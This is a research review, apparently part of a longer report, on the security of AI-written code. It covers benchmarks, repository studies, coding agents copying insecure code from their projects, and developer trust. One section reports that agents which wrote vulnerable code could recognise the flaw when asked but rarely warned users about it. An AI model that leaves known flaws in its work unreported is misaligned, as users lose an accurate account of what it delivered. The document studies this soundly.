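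In a smaller set of 250 programs, the solver found such a number, or similar proof of a flaw, in 90. Six scanners together flagged only 2 of those 90. Some of the 90 may not be exploitable, so the result doesn't show that scanners miss 98% of exploitable flaws. The solver considered individual calculations and assumed that n could be anything, while in the whole program an attacker may have no control over it. On a 64-bit computer, the total in this example normally wouldn't wrap around. Blain and Noiseux also founded the company that makes the tool, although six of the seven flaws they selected for a live test proved exploitable.

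The tests that run the code are better evidence on whether *working* code is getting safer, and they show a clear improvement. The best score on the original BaxBench rose from 35% with o3-mini to 60% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, though the later figure leaves out attacks that overload the server. It is uncertain how far the improvement extends beyond web backends and well-known flaws in Python projects.

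### Why a test score is not a production rate

A benchmark that finds flaws in 57% of working solutions does not imply that 57% of AI-written software is open to attack. The earlier formula for insecure copies per task, r × k, needs two more factors to describe flaws that attackers can actually use:

**Exploitable flaws per task = s × r × k × e**

Here, s is the share of tasks where the tested kind of flaw is possible, and e is the share of surviving flaws that an attacker can reach in the finished system. As before, r is the insecure share of the offered code, and k is the share of it that developers keep.

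Benchmarks measure only r, the rate at which assistants write insecure code on risky tasks. Their designers choose tasks with known dangers, so s, the share of tasks that carry a risk, is close to 1. Nobody reviews the code, so k, the share of flaws that survive review, is 1. The benchmarks also count a successful attack on an isolated program as a failure, even though a company might run the same program on a private network. In practice, attackers can exploit only a share of the surviving flaws, e. With invented values of s = 0.05, k = 0.8 and e = 0.5, an r of 0.57 gives 0.05 × 0.57 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.011, or about one exploitable flaw in 90 tasks.

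Benchmarks can also understate how often code is insecure. A SusVibes task tests for a flaw that somebody once fixed, so a solution that avoids that flaw may contain others. The new exploits in AutoBaxBuilder revealed many flaws in programs that had passed the original BaxBench tests. A benchmark score could therefore be too high or too low as an estimate for production code, and the only way to find out is to examine published software.

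### AI-written code in public repositories

Code usually isn't labeled with its author, so researchers have to rely on traces, such as a comment that credits ChatGPT or the name of the account that submitted the change.

In an early study, *Security Weaknesses of Copilot-Generated Code in GitHub Projects*, Fu and colleagues (2023) collected snippets that Copilot had generated and checked them for weaknesses. Schreiber and Tippe later examined 7,703 GitHub files attributed to AI tools. Surikov reports that they detected at least one weakness in 12.1% of the files, and that Python files had the highest rate. They compared AI tools and languages, so their results don't show whether human-written files would have done better.

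Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, did include human code. They searched GitHub for comments containing phrases such as "by ChatGPT", covering 11 tools, and removed comments that mentioned a tool for another reason. A comment may apply to a function or a whole file, so they used its position and wording to work out which code it described. In samples they checked by hand, this method was right for 87 of 100 functions and 98 of 100 files.

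The study compared each piece of AI code with up to two pieces of human code of similar length in the same project and language, preferably from a nearby folder. The human code had to predate the project's first visible use of AI. The human group is therefore unlikely to contain much unlabelled AI code, but its code is also older.

The scanner CodeQL produced 10.04 alerts per 1,000 lines of AI code and 13.56 per 1,000 lines of human code, so the rate for AI code was 26% lower. The two most common types of alert were for unused values and unused code, which are seldom dangerous. They made up about 45% of the alerts in AI code and 51% in human code, and excluding them reduces the difference to roughly 16%. The rate of high-risk alerts was almost the same, at 0.514 per 1,000 lines of AI code and 0.52 per 1,000 lines of human code.

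AI code had more high-risk alerts than human code in C, C#, JavaScript and Ruby, and fewer in C++, Java and Python.

These results look better for AI than those of Improta and colleagues, who found more flagged functions in models' Java code than in human code from GitHub. Improta and colleagues scanned code as the models wrote it, whereas Mao and colleagues scanned code that a developer had chosen, probably edited and then kept. Developers may have removed many of the flaws before the scan. People who credit an AI tool in a comment may also be unusually careful, and Mao and colleagues' study leaves out code from people who leave no such comment.

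Code from agents is easier to trace because agents can submit changes under their own names. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) uses an existing dataset that identifies the agent behind each pull request. The study covers 33,596 pull requests from five agents and 4,027 from people, submitted between December 2024 and July 2025 to GitHub projects with more than 100 stars.

Kraishan searched the added lines of Python, JavaScript and TypeScript in 8,933 of the pull requests for text that often indicates one of eight weaknesses, such as a password written into the code. At least one suspicious pattern appeared in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of the human ones. The differences per line between agents and people were negligible.

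The average conceals large differences between agents:

| Author | Pull requests searched | With a suspicious pattern | Median lines changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 571 | 1.6% | 96 |
| OpenAI Codex | 4,570 | 2.5% | 63 |
| People | 1,225 | 4.6% | 52 |
| Claude Code | 241 | 9.5% | 495 |

(The medians are for all of each author's pull requests, including those that Kraishan didn't search.)

Claude Code's high rate comes from only about 23 pull requests, and its changes were several times longer than the other agents', which gave the search more text to match. People also choose which agent to use for which job, so the table doesn't rank the agents by skill.

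Some of the code in the human group probably came from AI, because a developer can paste code from an assistant into a pull request without mentioning it. All the human pull requests came from 810 projects that agents had also worked on, but most of the agents' pull requests came from other projects. Code that matches a search pattern also isn't necessarily flawed. During development, one of Kraishan's search rules flagged ordinary import lines as path traversal, which inflated that category about 150-fold before the rule was corrected.

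Hard-coded passwords and keys appeared in 0.9% of the agents' pull requests and 2.2% of the human ones. Mao and colleagues also found fewer in AI code. Rashidi and Hamer and colleagues found the opposite when they asked models for standalone answers. A likely reason for the difference is that an established project already has a place to keep its secrets, so the agent doesn't need to invent one. If so, tests that ask for a complete program from scratch overstate how often agents hard-code secrets when working on existing software.

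Neither study shows that AI-written code in public projects is flawed at rates close to those in the benchmarks. But both used scanners or text searches, which often fail to detect that a security check is missing, a common failure in the tests. Nobody has yet tested a large, representative sample of published AI-written software by attacking it.

### Repairs by agents

The number of insecure copies also depends on how often people and agents repair them. In *Agents on the Patch Path*, Segal, Segal and colleagues (2026) checked whether agents were involved in fixes listed in GitHub's security advisories, which are public notices about flaws in software packages. They collected 35,774 advisories that GitHub had reviewed and searched the affected projects' histories.

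They looked for accounts belonging to known agents and for messages that credited an agent with a change. They also recorded weaker evidence, such as an agent instruction file in the project, which shows only that somebody had prepared the project for an agent. They removed 29 advisories because a person's name had matched an agent's.

That left 469 advisories, 448 of them with direct evidence that an agent had taken part in a linked change. Claude was the most common agent, followed by Copilot and Cursor. Of the flaws, 200 were rated high severity and 49 critical.

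Those 469 make up 1.3% of the advisories, but most of them date from 2026, when agents were much more widely used. GitHub's collection included 10,492 advisories from 2026 by late September. Even if all 469 were from that year, agents would have left visible traces in only about 4.5% of the fixes for that year's advisories. The true share could be higher, since developers can use an agent without crediting it.

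The researchers compared these advisories with others published in the same months only on GitHub's review time. Review took an average of 22 days for advisories with traces of an agent and 19 days for the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers didn't test whether the agents' repairs worked or identify who wrote the original flaws. A good repair to a widely used package can protect every program that installs the update, but it doesn't fix copies of the flawed code already pasted elsewhere.

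## Do coding agents copy insecure code already present in a project?

Coding agents often copy insecure patterns from the projects they work on, and they copy secure patterns too. They can therefore repeat an unrepaired flaw in new code.

Even the first version of Copilot was more likely to write insecure code when the file already contained some. In one test from *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, researchers had it complete a Python function that removes an email address from a database. Six of its 25 usable suggestions let an attacker insert database commands. The researchers then placed a second database function above the unfinished one. When the added function was safe, none of Copilot's 18 suggestions was vulnerable. When the added function was vulnerable, 17 of 18 suggestions were too. Changing the comments, the indentation or the choice of database library made much less difference.

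Models probably learn to copy insecure code during training. A programmer who writes one careless query tends to write others, so insecure functions in public code often appear near each other, and a model trained to predict the next token learns to continue the pattern. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), OpenAI's researchers predicted that their early coding model, Codex, would complete insecure code with more insecure code. They tested this with ordinary bugs, showing the model three solved problems before each new one. It wrote worse code when those solutions contained subtle bugs than when they were correct, and the difference was greater for larger models. As *Inverse Scaling* (2023) points out, larger models still wrote more correct code overall, but they may also have been better at imitating the bugs in the examples.

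A coding agent can test and revise its work, so it has more chances than Codex or the first Copilot had to avoid copying insecure code already in a project. Sun and colleagues tested whether agents still copy it.

### The same task in different surroundings

Sun and colleagues gave agents identical tasks in different versions of a project. The versions differed only in the security of *related code*, which is existing code that does a similar job. The instructions and tests stayed the same, so any difference in the results beyond chance must come from the surroundings. They scored each agent as follows:

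**Score = programs that work and pass every security test ÷ all programs the agent wrote**

The *gap* is the score in secure surroundings minus the score in insecure ones.

In the first experiment, agents wrote complete web backends. The researchers set each of 24 AutoBaxBench applications in four frameworks, making 96 tasks. The project already contained up to five finished applications, and the researchers prepared a secure and an insecure version of each. Each finished application could share at least one type of flaw with the new one. The new application did not use the finished ones, and the prompt did not mention them. The agents also attempted each task with no finished applications in the project.

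The second experiment used real C and C++ projects, including FFmpeg, which processes video, and Ghostscript, which processes documents. In these languages, a missing memory check can crash a program or let an attacker take control. The researchers chose 20 memory flaws that the projects had since fixed. They removed the code around each flaw and had agents write it again from a description of what it should do, which didn't mention the danger. For each task, they made two versions of the project, one where similar code elsewhere was secure and one where it was insecure. A solution succeeded if the project compiled and an input known to trigger the original flaw did not crash it.

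One task came from OpenSC, a set of tools for smart cards. The agent had to build the location of a file on a card by adding the file's two-byte number to the end of a path. The project contained nearly the same code for another type of card, shown here in simplified form:

```c
// Secure version only: stop if two more bytes won't fit
if (path->len >= MAX_SIZE - 2)
    return ERROR;

// Both versions: add the file's number to the path
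path->value[path->len++] = id / 256;
path->value[path->len++] = id % 256;
```

The program reserves a fixed amount of memory for the path. If the path already fills that memory, then without the check, the program writes the two new bytes into whatever comes next in memory.

GPT-5.6 Sol found the similar code in both versions of the project and copied it. In the secure version, that code included a check, which the agent copied too, and the attack failed. In the insecure version, the code had no check, the agent didn't add one, and the attack crashed the program.

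### How much the surroundings mattered

Sun and colleagues tested three agents on the backends and five on the C and C++ projects. They gave the agents no extra instructions about security or existing code. All figures below are in percentage points.

| Experiment | Effect of insecure neighbours | Effect of secure neighbours | Average gap | Range of gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web backends | −3.4 | +4.4 | 7.8 | up to 12.5 |
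| C and C++ projects | not measured | not measured | 35.4 | 25.0 to 49.0 |

The backend effects are small. Each agent wrote 288 programs under each condition, so a drop of 3.4 points is about ten programs, and chance could explain a drop that small for a single agent. The evidence is stronger for the three agents together, because insecure neighbours lowered every agent's score, by 2.1 to 4.5 points, and secure neighbours raised it, by 1.4 to 9.0 points. In further tests, where agents were told to follow the neighbours' style, five neighbours had a larger effect than one, whether they were secure or insecure.

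The backend score may also miss some copying. An application fails if it has even one flaw, so if it would have failed anyway, copying another flaw from neighbouring code doesn't lower the score.

In the C and C++ projects, the differences were much too large to be explained by a few unlucky programs. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 91.0% of its attempts when the surrounding code was secure and 42.0% when it was insecure. Sun and colleagues suggest that agents copied more here because they had to read the surrounding code to do the task, whereas the neighbouring backends were only examples. The similar code was also a closer match. In OpenSC, for example, a few lines could be reused almost unchanged.

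Some of the 35.4-point gap must come from secure code helping the agents, rather than from insecure code causing failures. The experiment can't show how much. The tasks make no sense outside their projects, so the researchers couldn't measure how the agents would have done with no related code.

The results also make it harder to give an agent a single *r*, the insecure share of its code. GPT-5.6 Sol's *r* on the same 20 tasks was at most 9% in one set of projects and at most 58% in the other, counting any failed builds as insecure. An agent's *r* on an empty project may therefore poorly predict its *r* on a project with existing code.

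### Only relevant flaws spread

In tests by Sun and colleagues, coding agents seemed to copy particular insecure patterns from neighbouring applications rather than take insecure neighbours as a sign that quality doesn't matter. When the neighbours had just one type of flaw, that type became more common in the new code, especially poorly protected passwords, path traversal and cross-site scripting (which lets an attacker run code in another visitor's browser). Other types barely changed. When the researchers surrounded each new backend with applications whose flaws could not occur in it, the effects were small and inconsistent, even when they told the agents to follow the neighbours' style.

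This may help explain an apparently conflicting result in *SoK* (2025), a review of security research on AI coding tools that includes some new experiments. *SoK* gave six models either the vulnerable or the repaired version of a C or C++ function, then asked for a different function in a different domain. The vulnerable versions raised the flaw rate by only 1.0 to 5.5 percentage points, and for each model the difference could have been due to chance. *SoK* concludes that models resist learning vulnerabilities from a single example.

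In the main request, the new function had to solve a different problem, so there was little reason to reuse the flawed lines. But the researchers report similar results when they asked for the same patterns and techniques, and the difference in tasks can't explain those. The measurements were also crude, because the researchers used a language model to judge which functions were vulnerable. The flaw rate rose for all six models, by 3.3 points on average, so the results are consistent with either a small effect or none.

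### Comments and deleted code

Code that never runs can still influence an assistant. Programmers often disable lines of code by turning them into comments, which the computer ignores but the assistant still reads. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Comment Traps*, found commented-out code in 13% of the Python files in 6,403 popular projects. They then removed the known defective lines from 1,000 Python files and had Copilot and Cursor fill the gap, with and without the old lines nearby as a comment.

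Commented-out code containing defects increased the number of defects in completions by 21% to 25% on average, depending on the tool and model. In the worst case, defects rose by 58%, from 416 to 658 per 1,000 completions. Harmless commented-out code of the same length had less effect. However, only 207 of the 1,000 original defects were security weaknesses, and most of the others concerned matters such as maintainability.

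Defects still increased after the researchers deleted the second half of each comment, so the assistants must have worked out the rest of the pattern or written a similar defect themselves, rather than simply removing the comment marks. Defects also increased when the researchers put a "Vulnerable" label around the old lines. Telling the assistants not to refer to the commented-out code reduced defects by at most 22%.

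In *Tab, Tab, Bug*, Lyu, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied editors that suggest a programmer's next change without being asked. These editors send a model the code near the cursor, recently viewed files and recent edits. In one set of ten tests, the edit history contained an unsafe database query, made by joining pieces of text, while the code at the cursor used safe queries. The editor Cursor suggested the unsafe form in eight tests, Copilot and Trae in seven each, and Zed in none.

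In another ten tests, the researchers typed a password into the code and immediately undid the change. The editors suggested putting it back in seven to ten of the tests. This is better evidence of copying than the query results, because a model could hardly produce the deleted password by chance. A model may write an unsafe query without any example, and Lyu and colleagues did not repeat the query tests with a clean history to rule that out.

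Better models did not solve the problem. When the surrounding code gave no hint about which encryption or hash function to use, the four editors suggested a weak one in 57.5% of tests, compared with 90% for Zeta, an open model that Lyu and colleagues tested separately. When insecure material came from elsewhere in the project or the edit history, the editors did slightly worse than Zeta on average. Each editor had ten tests per situation, which is too few to rank the products.

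### Telling agents how to treat existing code

Developers often tell an agent to match the style of the project. Sun and colleagues tested this instruction and two others that might reduce copying. One was "Be careful when using existing code, and don't bring in bugs from it." The other told the agent to follow security best practices and avoid common vulnerabilities, without mentioning existing code.

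The table gives the gap between secure and insecure surroundings for the five agents in the C and C++ projects, in percentage points.

| Added instruction | Smallest gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 49 |
| Follow the project's structure and style | 39 | 55 |
| Be careful with existing code, or follow security best practice | 11 | 32 |

Asking agents to follow the project's style widened the gap for every agent. In the backend experiment, it doubled the drop in GLM 5.3's score caused by insecure neighbouring applications, from 4.5 to 9.0 points, and also made secure ones more helpful. But the backend instruction included the location of the neighbouring applications and a request to explore them, so some of the effect may come from agents reading files they would otherwise have ignored.

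Telling agents to be careful narrowed the gap in the C and C++ projects but had mixed results for backends. Claude Opus 5 did as well with insecure neighbours as with none, GLM 5.3 improved somewhat, and GPT-5.6 Sol did not improve. Agents told to be careful also gained less from secure neighbours than agents told to follow the existing style. The instruction seems to have made agents rely less on existing code without helping them tell good examples from bad ones.

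The one-sentence security instruction raised scores whether the related code was secure or insecure. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate in the C and C++ projects rose from 91% to 100% with secure related code and from 42% to 68% with insecure related code. The instruction also improved backends written with no related code nearby. For three of the five agents, it narrowed the gap between secure and insecure related code more than the specific warning about existing code did, but the warning worked better for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

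### Agents can recognize the flaws they copy

Agents may copy insecure code because they don't know it is insecure. To find out, Sun and colleagues returned to the vulnerable C and C++ programs that three of the agents had written when the surrounding code was insecure. They made two copies of each conversation and continued both. In one, they asked the agent to review its code for bugs, and in the other, they asked why it had written the code that way.

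On average, the agents identified the specific flaw in 69.9% of the reviews. Vague warnings and unrelated bugs didn't count. In 76.5% of the explanations, the agents said they had followed other code in the project that had a similar flaw.

The agents seldom mentioned the flaw unprompted. In their closing messages, Claude Opus 5.5 warned the user about it for 11.8% of its vulnerable programs and Claude Opus 5 for 5.9%. GLM 5.3, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra never did.

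The review rate doesn't prove that the agents knew about the flaws while writing. They may not have considered the flaws until the researchers' question gave them a reason to look. The researchers also asked only agents whose code was vulnerable, so they can't say how often a review would raise false alarms about secure code. The agents' explanations of their own choices may be wrong, but they agree with the controlled comparison, which is much better evidence that the surrounding code made the difference.

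Other studies have found the same gap between models' security knowledge and the code they write, even with no insecure project to copy from. Blain and Noiseux showed models 89 programs that the models had written and a solver had proved flawed, and the models identified 70 as vulnerable. In *SoK*, a different review with the same short title, Patir, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested models on 6,382 questions about secure coding. Models that answered more questions correctly tended to write safer code, but they still failed to apply many of the principles that their answers had gotten right.

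Thinking about security doesn't guarantee secure code either. *SecReason* (2026) examined the working notes that some models write before they answer, and found that the models usually drafted the final code early in those notes. Among the programs whose notes mentioned security, between 5.4% and 61.1% still failed the security tests.

People also copy insecure code, like the participant in Acar and colleagues' experiment who knowingly used a dangerous snippet. In both cases, copying existing code was a quick way to finish a task whose instructions didn't mention security.

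### How this differs from copying a forum answer

A developer who copies from Stack Overflow has chosen the page and may have seen the comments beneath the answer. An agent chooses its own examples from the project, and the developer may never learn which file it followed. The example also looks more trustworthy than a stranger's answer because it is part of working software that other people maintain.

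Developers usually want an agent to follow the project's conventions, because code that handles errors, names variables and calls libraries the way the rest of the project does is easier to maintain. In the OpenSC task, the agent found where the project had already solved the problem and reused that solution, as a sensible programmer might. Sun and colleagues didn't give the tasks to human programmers, so their results can't show whether agents copy flaws from a project more often than people do.

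Forum code can still be the original source of the insecure code an agent copies. A developer may have pasted an insecure snippet into a project years ago, and an agent that now reads the file may repeat the pattern in several new places, even without access to Stack Overflow. Sun and colleagues did not trace where the flaws in their projects came from, so this route is plausible but unmeasured.

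Sun and colleagues recommend that developers repair known vulnerabilities before giving agents new work, because a repair replaces a bad example with a good one for the agent's next task. Like correcting a forum answer, repairing a project's code doesn't fix copies already made.

### Does insecurity build up over time?

Sun and colleagues worry about a cycle in which an agent copies a flaw, the project accepts the new code, and later agents have two bad examples to follow instead of one. "The least careful contributor," they write, could set the standard for everyone who follows. They point out that agents write a growing share of code while people review less of it, and cite Google's statement that agents generate 75% of its new code.

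The researchers measured only one step of this cycle. No agent in the experiments worked on a project that earlier agents had changed over many rounds. The closest evidence is that five pieces of insecure neighbouring code did more harm than one, but the researchers had prepared all five.

A rough calculation shows why the result of a single step doesn't settle the matter. Let x be the share of similar code in a project that is insecure. Assume that the chance of a new insecure copy rises in a straight line from GPT-5.6 Sol's 9% when x is 0 to its 58% when x is 1:

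**Chance that the new code is insecure = 0.09 + 0.49x**

This chance equals x when x is 0.09 ÷ 0.51, or about 18%. As the agent added more code, the insecure share would move towards 18%, falling if all the similar code was insecure at the start and rising if all of it was secure. The number of insecure copies would keep growing in both cases because the project would be growing.

The straight line is an assumption. If agents instead follow whichever pattern is more common, a mostly secure project could settle at about 9% and a mostly insecure one at about 58%, so early mistakes would matter a great deal. Sun and colleagues compared only the two extremes in the C and C++ projects, so their data can't show which assumption is more accurate. Both calculations also leave out reviews, scans and later repairs, which could remove flaws before an agent copies them.

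The 20 C and C++ tasks are not typical programming tasks. The researchers started with 1,507 known vulnerabilities and kept the 804 whose repair changed a single function. An automatic search found similar code elsewhere in the project for 253 of those. The researchers reviewed about 50 by hand and kept 20, from five projects. The large gaps therefore apply to tasks where a known flaw is possible and the project already contains closely similar code. Such tasks may be a minority.

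The researchers also edited the related code by hand to create the missing version of each pair, and checked that their edits didn't affect the original flaw. In a real project, some of the similar code may be secure and some insecure, and an agent that reads both might detect the difference. The test for C and C++ checked only whether the project compiled and whether one known attack worked, so a program that passed could still have contained mistakes or other flaws.

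The agents also had no internet access, unlike in everyday work. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to retrieve the project's original source code in half of its C and C++ attempts and failed every time. With a connection, it might have found the repaired code, or an old copy that still had the flaw. A direct test of the cycle would have agents make dozens of changes to the same project, with ordinary tools and reviews, and attack the software after each change.

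## Do developers check a model's suggestion more carefully than a forum answer?

No known experiment has directly compared how carefully developers check model suggestions and forum answers. Separate studies show that people often keep insecure code from both sources. In one early experiment, people who used an assistant wrote less secure programs than people who didn't, but most later experiments found little difference.

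### How much code each source supplies

Assistants and agents are now everyday tools. Sun and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 15,000 professional developers in which 68% used coding agents daily at work. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) reports that GitHub Copilot alone had more than 20 million users by mid-2025. Kraishan used a dataset of close to a million pull requests from agents, across more than 100,000 projects, in under a year.

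Developers still consult Stack Overflow, although activity on the site has fallen. For *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) gave a programming task to 159 developers hired through a freelancing site. All but one commonly used AI tools, but 84 said they had used Stack Overflow for the task.

Copying also needn't fall as much as new questions do, because people can copy answers that are years old. Stack Overflow's own count of copying predates ChatGPT, so it can't show how much people copy now. The other figures count users and pull requests, so we can't work out comparable values of N, the number of tasks each source serves.

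### From a request to finished code

A forum user searches, picks a page, chooses among the answers and usually sees votes and comments. The code seldom fits the new program exactly, so the user may have to read it closely enough to change it. Users could notice a flaw at any of these steps, but they often miss it. Help Net Security's *Secure coding in Java* reported that the most upvoted answers are sometimes insecure, and the comments on the Node.js file server included false reassurances. Many developers also use the code as they found it. In a study of 289 files that credited Stack Overflow, only 31.5% of the developers had changed the code before using it.

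An assistant removes most of these steps. For *Lost at C*, Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022) built one modelled on Copilot. When a programmer stopped typing for three quarters of a second, it showed a suggestion already fitted to the surrounding code, which the programmer could accept by pressing one key. The programmer saw no competing answers or objections from other people.

Searching can also teach people things they didn't know to ask about. In an experiment in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava et al., 2022), participants had to sign a message with a cryptographic key. The assistant's code often used libraries whose documentation warns that they are insecure. One participant got code with a missing import line, worked out the library's name from the error message, checked that the program ran and submitted it, all without needing to open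 the documentation.

A developer using an agent may first see the code as a finished change to several files. Reading it all takes time, and the agent has often already reported that the tests pass. But a developer can ask an assistant or agent about a suspicious line and get an immediate reply, while a question under an old forum answer may go unanswered.

### Why people keep code they don't trust

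In *A Qualitative Investigation of Insecure Code Propagation from Online Forums*, Bai, Akgul and Mazurek (2019) asked developers why they had reused insecure forum code. They picked Stack Overflow answers with common cryptography mistakes, such as fixed keys and fixed starting values, and searched GitHub for projects with closely matching code. They sent the projects' developers about 2,250 invitations that did not mention security, and 133 people completed a survey. The researchers interviewed 15 of them and pointed out the flaw during the interviews.

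Most participants knew that forum code could be insecure and used it anyway. Some trusted their own ability to check it, sometimes wrongly, but the majority said they would have to learn more about security to check it properly. Others cared more about getting the program to work, or thought that security was the job of a separate team or a service provider. A few said that security didn't matter for the project, even though the code encrypted data.

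The study explains why k, the share of insecure code that people keep, might be high, but it can't measure k because the researchers contacted only developers whose projects seemed to contain a flaw. About 6% of the invitations led to a completed survey. More than half of the respondents were invited because of the same mistake, using too few rounds of calculation to turn a password into an encryption key. This makes passwords quicker to guess, but it is less obvious than writing the key into the program.

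Users of Google's Gemini gave Jost and colleagues similar reasons for trusting it. Forty-one said they could check its suggestions against their own knowledge or other sources. But one said they trusted its code because they didn't know enough about security to tell whether it was insecure.

### Two early experiments with different results

Perry and colleagues recruited 47 people, mostly university students, and gave 33 of them an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex. The other 14 worked without one. Everyone could search the web and had up to two hours for a set of short tasks. The researchers then read each answer and judged its security.

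| Task | Secure answers with the assistant | Secure answers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text (Python) | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only (Python) | 12% | 29% |
| Add a row to a database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% |
| Write a number with commas (C) | 21% | 14% |

The file task shows how an assistant's answer can look finished when it isn't. One participant asked for a function that opens a file, then asked the assistant to refuse anything outside the permitted folder, `/safedir`. The assistant added a check on the first few letters of the path, and the participant accepted it:

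```python
# Insecure: "/safedir/../etc/passwd" passes this check
if path.startswith("/safedir"):
    return open(path)

# Safe: work out the real location first
real = os.path.realpath(path)
if os.path.commonpath([real, "/safedir"]) == "/safedir":
    return open(real)
```

Participants who got this right usually already knew they needed to work out the real path, or learned it while searching the web.

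On every task, the assistant's users also rated their own answers as more secure, on average, than the other group rated theirs. One said, "I will test this later but I'll trust my AI for now." On the file task, users whose answers were insecure trusted the assistant much more than those whose answers were secure, but only four people gave secure answers. Trust may not have caused the mistakes, since people who know more about security may both distrust the assistant and write better code.

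The evidence that the assistant made code less secure is weaker than people often suggest. When the researchers adjusted for experience and combined all five tasks, the difference between the groups narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056). The researchers write that 7% of the unassisted database answers let an attacker insert commands, compared with 36% of the assisted ones, but their table gives 21% for the unassisted answers. Each person in the smaller group counts for 7 percentage points in the table, so a difference between 21% and 36% could easily be due to chance.

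Sandoval and colleagues found little added risk from using an assistant. They gave 58 students two weeks to write 11 C functions for managing a shopping list, and half of the students had an assistant. Three researchers read all the code and counted weaknesses. The assisted students had fewer severe weaknesses on average per line of code that compiled, and a statistical test indicated that their true rate was at most 10% higher than the other group's.

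That test doesn't show that the rates were equal, and the result depends partly on counting weaknesses per line, since the assisted students wrote longer programs. Among functions that passed the basic tests, the assisted group averaged 2.24 severe weaknesses per function and the other group 2.14. The assisted students also completed more functions, 124 compared with 84, so their working code contained 278 severe weaknesses in total, 54% more than the other group's 180.

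These weaknesses also differed in kind from those in most of Perry and colleagues' tasks. The most common was failing to check whether a pointer, which holds a location in memory, was empty. Students often made this mistake with or without help.

The type of task probably explains much of the disagreement. In Python and JavaScript, a secure answer often depended on choosing a good library or knowing one rule, and people could find either by searching. Writing safe C requires care on almost every line, which people can't get from a search. Perry and colleagues' C task supports this explanation, because it was the only one of their tasks on which people using the assistant gave a larger share of secure answers. Jost and colleagues describe a 25-person experiment by Asare and colleagues that also used C. People using Copilot wrote more secure code for the harder problem, but Copilot made no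 difference on the easier one.

Sandoval and colleagues used the weaker of the two models, so a stronger model doesn't explain the better result in C. But the experiments also differed in their time limits, how the assistant presented its code and what the researchers counted as a flaw. With samples this small, some of the difference between the results could be chance.

### Do the results hold with newer assistants?

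Both experiments used models from before ChatGPT. Jost and colleagues ran a larger experiment with Gemini, in which developers built part of a website where users register, log in and manage a list of links. One group used the free version, another used the paid version and a third used no AI. All could consult other sources, and the researchers told everyone to pay attention to security. They checked the 138 working programs for five flaws.

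| Flaw | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passwords stored insecurely | 40% | 17% | 20% |
| User's text can change a database query | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| Attacker can run code in a visitor's browser | 79% | 85% | 66% |
| Another site can send requests as a logged-in user | 96% | 93% | 96% |
| Input not properly checked | 83% | 90% | 78% |

On average, programs written without AI avoided 1.8 of the five flaws, compared with 2.1 for those written with free Gemini and 2.3 with paid Gemini. These differences could be due to chance (p = 0.08), but the sample was too small to rule out a modest benefit. Password storage and database queries improved most, and models also did well on both in Rashidi's comparison with forum answers.

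Perry and colleagues' finding about overconfidence with AI hardly appeared in this study. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the security of their programs at 5.2 without AI and about 5.4 or 5.5 with it. All three groups were too confident, because their programs had more than half of the flaws on average.

The experiment by Mousavi and colleagues also found no significant security benefit or harm from using Copilot. They hired 44 professional developers through another freelancing site and had each complete one Java task with Copilot, then running on GPT-4o, and one without AI. One program had to open an encrypted connection, and the other had to get a user's permission to read their Gmail account. The developers knew the researchers would judge the security of their code.

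None of the programs was fully secure, though a single misuse from a long list was enough to fail. For example, all 44 connection programs failed to check that the server's certificate carried the right name. Only three programs accepted every certificate, which was the main flaw in the Android apps. But the researchers had set up the computers so that Java's normal check would succeed, so nobody saw the certificate errors that tempt developers to switch it off.

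With Copilot, 20 of 22 developers got the Gmail program working, in an average of 23 minutes, compared with 10 of 22 without it, who took 62 minutes. None of the programs was secure, so Copilot doubled the number of working but insecure programs, while the share that were insecure stayed the same. Stack Overflow had a similar effect in Acar and colleagues' Android experiment.

The newer experiments therefore don't support a general claim that assistants make people write less secure code. They also don't show that current agents are safe to use without checking, because the participants used older models and mostly wrote small programs.

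### How professionals review a model's work

People can reject a model's code for many reasons, so a rejection doesn't prove that they noticed a flaw. Sandoval and colleagues traced one mistake, in which a program keeps using a piece of text after its memory may have been released. The mistake ended up in the final code of 24 students who used the assistant, and in 17 of those cases it had first appeared in a suggestion. The assistant suggested it to these students 230 times in total, and they accepted it 53 times.

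This does not show that k is 23%. Suggestions appeared whenever a student paused, so the same one could appear repeatedly, and students may have ignored it because they were still thinking. The count also excludes students who had removed the mistake from their code by the end.

Professional developers also miss flaws in suggested code. Jost and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment by Oh and colleagues with 30 professional developers, in which those whose assistant had been tampered with to suggest insecure code were more likely to write it.

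In *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), Bappy, Hossain and colleagues interviewed 15 professional developers about security, then watched 14 of them work with a coding agent that used Gemini 2.5 Pro. The developers could choose to add a feature, start a project or fix a bug. The instructions didn't mention security, but each task had a hidden security risk.

In the interviews, several developers compared the agent to a junior colleague, said they read its code before running it, and mostly rated their trust in it between 4 and 7 out of 10. Few acted on this caution during the tasks. At least 12 of the 14 left security out of their first request (the paper gives both 12 and 14), even though they had just discussed it. Only two found a security problem that the task hadn't pointed out.

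One of the two was adding a page where users edit their profiles. She saw that the agent's code took the user's identity from the request itself, so anyone could change another person's profile by sending a different ID. The other asked the agent whether any security concerns remained, and it pointed out a way to overload the server that he hadn't considered. Neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI predicted who would find a problem.

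Bappy and colleagues conclude that developers now think about security mainly when they review code rather than when they write it. That fits what participants said, but the study had no group working without AI and no earlier observations of the same people, so it can't establish that they used to be more careful. Some participants may also have been less careful because nobody was going to use the code. One was satisfied with the result but said he wouldn't have accepted it in his real job.

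Even a good security review helps only if the developer acts on it. One participant in Mousavi and colleagues' study asked Copilot to review his working Gmail program for security. Copilot recommended storing credentials more safely, but he finished the task without changing anything.

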